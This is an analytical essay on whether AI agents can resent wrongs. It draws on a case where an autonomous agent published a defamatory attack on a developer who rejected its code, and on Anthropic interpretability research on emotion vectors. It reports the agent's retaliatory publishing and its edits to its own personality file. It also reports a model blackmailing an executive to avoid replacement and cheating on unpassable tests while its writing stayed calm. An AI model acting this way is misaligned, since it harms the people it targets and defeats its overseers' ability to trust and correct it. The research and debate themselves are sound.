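The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the agent's operator came forward anonymously after six days and called the project a social experiment. According to the operator's statement, which Shambaugh published but could not verify, the agent's job was to find and fix bugs in scientific software and blog about its work. The operator seldom sent it more than ten words at a time. When the agent mentioned a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denies ordering the article or reading it before it appeared.

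The operator also released the file that defined the agent's personality. It describes the agent as a "scientific programming God" and includes instructions to have strong opinions, not to let humans or other AIs bully it, and not to be "an asshole". The agent could edit this file itself, and the operator does not know when the line about refusing to stand down was added.

Shambaugh estimates a 75 per cent chance that the agent wrote the article without the operator's direction or approval, a 20 per cent chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5 per cent chance that a human was posing as an AI. The agent submitted its code, attacked him and later apologised during 59 hours of continuous activity, and it researched and wrote its long posts faster than a person could. However, the operator is anonymous, could have sent the agent messages throughout, and may have invented the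 file.

Even if the file is genuine, it doesn't fully explain the article. It prepared the agent to look out for bullying, but it contains nothing to suggest that rejecting code is bullying, still less prejudice. If nobody directed the article, that idea must have come from the language model. The operator had switched between models from several companies, so it is hard to know which one wrote the article, let alone what was happening inside that model.

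### Emotion patterns in Claude

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, researchers at the AI company Anthropic looked inside one of their own models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, for the causes of such behaviour (Sofroniew, Kauvar et al., 2026). They chose 171 emotion words, including "angry", "resentful", "indignant" and "compassionate". For each word, they had the model write 1,200 very short stories about a character who felt that way, without using the word or a direct synonym.

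As a language model processes a piece of text, it represents each word or part of a word as a long list of numbers, called activations. Sofroniew and colleagues averaged the activations over all the stories about one emotion, and then subtracted the average for all the emotions:

emotion vector = average for this emotion − average for all emotions

The researchers also removed patterns that were common in emotionally neutral conversations. The resulting "angry" vector is a direction in which the activations tend to move when the text involves anger. When they sorted the vectors into ten groups by similarity, anger, hostility and frustration fell into the same group. So a strongly active "angry" vector does not by itself show whether the model is representing a wrong or only an obstacle.

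In one of their test messages, a writer in a situation like Marta's says that a coworker has been taking credit for her work for months and has just been promoted for a project the writer built alone. She says she wants to scream. The message never mentions anger, but both the "angry" and "loving" vectors became active. The researchers measured this just before the model began its reply. In a separate test, they found that measurements at that point predict the reply's emotional tone better than measurements at the end of the user's message. The combination of "angry" and "loving" resembles Joan's indignation and pity, though the "loving" vector was active for all twelve messages in the test, including one about a child's first steps.

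To test whether the vectors affect behaviour, the researchers added a vector to the model's activations as it ran, which they call steering. In one test, the model plays an email assistant that learns it will soon be replaced and that the executive in charge is having an affair. An early version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed him in 22 per cent of runs. Steering towards "desperate" at a strength of 0.05, or 5 per cent of the typical size of the activations, raised this to 72 per cent. Steering towards "calm" by the same amount reduced it to zero.

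Anger had a less regular effect. Blackmail peaked when the researchers added the "angry" vector at a strength of about 0.025, then declined at higher strengths, apparently because extreme anger disrupted the model's planning. At a strength of 0.1, the model told the whole company about the affair, which left it nothing to threaten the executive with. This looks like the wish for payback that Nussbaum criticises, or like a responder who gives up two dollars so that a greedy proposer loses eight. The resemblance is not surprising, because the model learned from human writing how angry people behave.

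The researchers say that their results do not show that the model feels anything. They use the term "functional emotions" for patterns of expression and behaviour that are modelled on those of people in an emotional state and depend on internal representations of emotion concepts. The vectors respond to the emotions of any character, including the user and people in stories. So even if someone had found the "angry" vector active while MJ Rathbun was writing its article, this would not show that the agent was angry, because the same vector would presumably be active while the model wrote a furious letter for a character in a novel.

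Calm wording does not show that the vectors are inactive, either. The researchers gave the model programming tests that it could not pass honestly. It cheated about 5 per cent of the time when they steered it strongly against the "desperate" vector, and about 70 per cent when they steered it strongly towards it. In one of the transcripts they published, the model cheats while its prose stays entirely calm.

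### Recognising a wrong

Some of the evidence about Sonnet 4.5 bears on whether a machine can recognise wrongs, but not on whether it can resent them. In one test, a user asked for ways to make a mobile game more engaging for young, lower-income players who already spent heavily on its games of chance. The "angry" vector was active as the model worked through how the plan would exploit these people. Its activity fell somewhat when the model refused, and further when the model offered other help. The vector was also active during training, when the model refused to help design features meant to addict children.

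Nobody had wronged the model in these cases, so the response has the form of indignation. The model also correctly identified people whom the plan would have exploited. MJ Rathbun did much worse when it mistook a rule that helped beginners for prejudice. Language models can evidently recognise some wrongs, but a model that recognises an obvious wrong may still fail when it has to understand somebody's reasons.

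A better test would keep the harm the same and vary the fault. Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single detail in this way to test for fear, using messages that differed only in how much of a painkiller the writer had taken. The "terrified" vector became more active when the dose was dangerous. One could write two more versions of the message about the stolen credit, one in which a server failure wipes out the work and another in which the coworker did credit the writer but someone deleted the slide. If the "angry" vector became less active in these versions while the "sad" one did not, the model would be distinguishing a wrong from a loss.

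The bargaining experiments would be harder to adapt. A language model has probably read about the ultimatum game, so if it refused two dollars out of ten, it might only be repeating what people are known to do. An experimenter could get round this by disguising the game and varying what the proposer could have offered. But the model also has no use for two dollars, so we could learn little from its refusal about how much it minds the offer. The players would have to divide something the model needed for a task it was trying to complete. The same applies to experiments in which a model watches two others and can pay to punish one of them.

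Sofroniew and colleagues compared Sonnet 4.5 with the same model before Anthropic trained it to be an assistant. The emotion vectors behaved much the same in both versions, which suggests that the model learned most of these patterns from human writing. The two versions also had similar preferences among tasks, except that harmful tasks ranked lower for the finished model. So the model's aversion to wrongdoing came at least partly from deliberate training, which Hume would have called education.

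### Resenting a wrong

Resenting someone involves at least feeling that he had no business acting as he did, and the settled resentment Butler describes lasts for days or years. Such resentment is hard to attribute to Sonnet 4.5, partly because the model's emotion vectors mainly reflect whatever emotion is relevant to the next few words. The researchers also tried to detect a lasting emotion that a character was not currently expressing. Their detector did well on dialogues like those they had built it from, but on ordinary text it responded most strongly to passages with little emotion in them.

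This difference may not matter much, because a language model can look back at earlier text, and an agent can keep notes. According to its instructions, MJ Rathbun would start each session afresh, and its files were its memory. A grievance written in such a file could carry over to later sessions, and the agent could take it up again whenever it read the file.

A more serious difficulty is that the model seems to have no separate way of representing its own emotions. Sofroniew and colleagues found that it distinguishes the speaker's emotions from the other party's, but uses the same two sets of vectors whether the speaker is the human or the assistant. They think it would be wrong to dismiss this as role play, because the model does all its work by playing an assistant, so the character's emotions affect what it does. This is a good reason to take the vectors seriously as causes of behaviour,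 but it does not show that anyone is resentful. An actor who gets so absorbed in a part that he really hits someone may still not resent him.

Strawson's account makes the question easier to investigate because it treats resentment as part of a larger pattern that includes accepting excuses and feeling indignation and guilt. MJ Rathbun showed a little of this pattern when it published an apology. But the article stayed online afterwards, which is odd if the agent had really disowned it. The operator also reports telling the agent to act more professionally, which may have prompted the apology.

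Even the complete pattern of responses might not amount to resentment, since Strawson was writing about feelings. In *Agency in Humans and AI*, Chai and Railton (2025) see little reason to believe that present AI agents have conscious experiences, though they add that very little is understood about such experiences. If resentment has to be felt, nobody has shown that a language model can resent. If it only requires responding to people's conduct in the right ways, a future model might be capable of it, and researchers could test whether it was.

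### Blaming the agent or its operator

Resentment is easiest to justify when it is directed at the operator. The operator's main defence is an excuse of the "I didn't mean to" kind, but someone who gives an agent a combative personality, tells it to answer critics however it likes and does not read what it publishes shows little regard for the people the agent deals with. The operator resembles Smith's man who throws a stone over a wall without looking, except that the agent did harm someone, and the operator then left it running for six days.

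Resentment at the agent is harder to justify. McGeer argues that if resentment makes a demand, it should be directed only at those who can understand and meet that demand. The agent could read a complaint and write a relevant reply, so in this respect it was more like a person than a dog or a small child is. But to meet a demand, it would have to go on treating people better, and its operator could undo any improvement by editing a file or switching models. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub, the site where the dispute took place, to preserve the agent's account as a public record. This is how people deal with a hazard, and it is close to what Strawson called the objective attitude.

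Chai and Railton suggest that society could hold AI agents accountable without settling any of this. Companies already have legal duties and can be fined or broken up, though a company itself has no unified mind and no "distinctively moral emotions". It only has to be able to pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break rules, and gain or lose by the results. Chai and Railton think that, for now, responsibility for what an AI agent does seems to lie with its producer or user. But if an agent causes harm and neither is at fault, they think a penalty such as restricting its resources or freedom could teach it to behave better.

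Such a penalty would not require anyone to resent the agent. Strawson would count it as training, which people also give to dogs. The comparison with companies therefore supports holding an agent liable more than resenting it. The penalty would also have to reach the right agent. Chai and Railton point out that AI systems can be hard to identify because they run partly on remote computers and their makers keep updating or replacing them. MJ Rathbun had one name and one GitHub account, but its text came from several models in turn.

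### Whether to build in indignation

The best reason to give machines something like indignation is that an obedient machine will help a swindler as readily as anyone else. Chai and Railton argue that AI agents need some independent judgement of harm and unfairness. They compare these agents with children, who from the age of three or four resist adults' requests that they think would be harmful or unfair to themselves or others. Sonnet 4.5 showed similar resistance when it refused to help exploit gamblers. Machines could also help enforce rules by keeping records of how others have behaved and refusing to deal with cheats. If fear of resentment restrains people, as Butler thought, a dishonest firm might hesitate to use software that would object.

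All of this requires a machine to judge that something is unfair and act on that judgement, but it is less clear that the machine also needs anything like anger. People may need anger because, as Butler noticed, cool reflection seldom moves them to resist injustice. Designers can make a machine refuse without it. In the steering experiments, adding anger made Sonnet 4.5 harsher, and adding a large amount also made it worse at planning. But this anger was added artificially, and a milder response to the facts of a case might do less damage.

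Sofroniew and colleagues warn that a model trained to suppress every negative emotion might fail to recognise alarming situations, or might learn to hide the pattern while continuing to act on it. The case of composed cheating shows that a pattern can affect what a model does without appearing in what it writes. They suggest monitoring the vectors instead, so that strong anger or desperation alerts a human. This seems sensible, though an alarm that responds to any character's anger will also be triggered by harmless requests, such as help with writing a revenge tragedy.

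The case against building anger into a machine is that the machine may be wrong about who has injured it or anyone else, and can do a great deal of harm before someone corrects it. About a quarter of the comments Shambaugh saw online took the agent's side, mostly where someone had linked to the agent's article and seldom where people had read his account or the full discussion. A well-written complaint discourages readers from putting themselves in the accused man's place, as Smith's spectator does, because they feel they already know what happened. Checking every claim would also take far longer than producing the complaint did.

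Retaliation also involves almost no time or risk for a machine. People usually let small slights go because attacking someone in public takes time and puts their own reputation at risk. An anonymous agent has neither reason for restraint. Shambaugh points out that one person with a hundred agents could harass thousands of people without being traced. Unlike Hume's weak creatures, these agents could make anyone with a name and a job feel the effects of a grievance, justified or not.

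A designer could let a machine judge that people are being wronged but limit how it may respond. The machine could refuse to take part, explain why, and report the matter to someone with the authority to investigate. It would not publish accusations or punish anyone on its own judgement. People accept similar limits when they leave punishing thieves to the courts, though many are still furious with the thief.

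### Indignation without resentment

MJ Rathbun complained on its own behalf, whereas Sonnet 4.5's anger vector was active when the victims were gamblers and children. This contrast suggests the idea of building a machine that is indignant for others but never resentful for itself. It is unclear whether Strawson would call such a machine a moral idiot or a saint, but it would be roughly the reverse of his moral solipsist, who is never indignant for others.

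A machine that felt indignation but not resentment might still have a sense of justice, depending largely on whether it also had something like guilt. If it condemned everyone else's wrongs and never its own, it would be merely self-righteous. But if it also held itself to the demands it made of others, it would lack only the demand that others treat it well. Some people come close to this, such as a nurse who puts up with any amount of rudeness to herself but is fierce when someone neglects a patient.

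The nurse, however, knows what it is like to be slighted, which may be how she recognises when a patient is slighted. If resentment and indignation rest on the same demand for regard, a machine that never demanded regard for itself might not understand what it was demanding for others. It might still learn to recognise slights from people's descriptions, just as a man who has never been poor can learn which remarks humiliate the poor, but it would probably miss more cases than the nurse does.

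It is uncertain whether training could separate indignation from resentment. Anthropic's assistant training made Sonnet 4.5's "spiteful" and "obstinate" vectors less active, and the "angry" vector could still respond to the exploitation of others. But the model uses the same "angry" vector for every character, so training that weakened its anger on the assistant's behalf might also weaken its anger on other people's behalf. A model could also easily present resentment as indignation. MJ Rathbun, for example, could have presented its complaint as a defence of AI contributors in general, or of matplotlib's users, who were missing out on faster code. To tell the difference, someone would have to ask who stood to gain from the complaint.

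Whether the machine would be a saint also depends on whether anyone can wrong it. If it has no feelings or interests, it has nothing to resent, and its silence about its own treatment is merely accurate. If it does have interests, then its makers will have trained it not to mind how they treat it, which is the sort of servility Rousseau feared for the baby whose nurse had hit him. Chai and Railton ask whether people can expect AI agents to respect people's rights while insisting that the agents have none. A machine that was indignant on behalf of everyone who could be wronged might eventually object to the treatment of other machines, and it would then need a reason to leave itself out.
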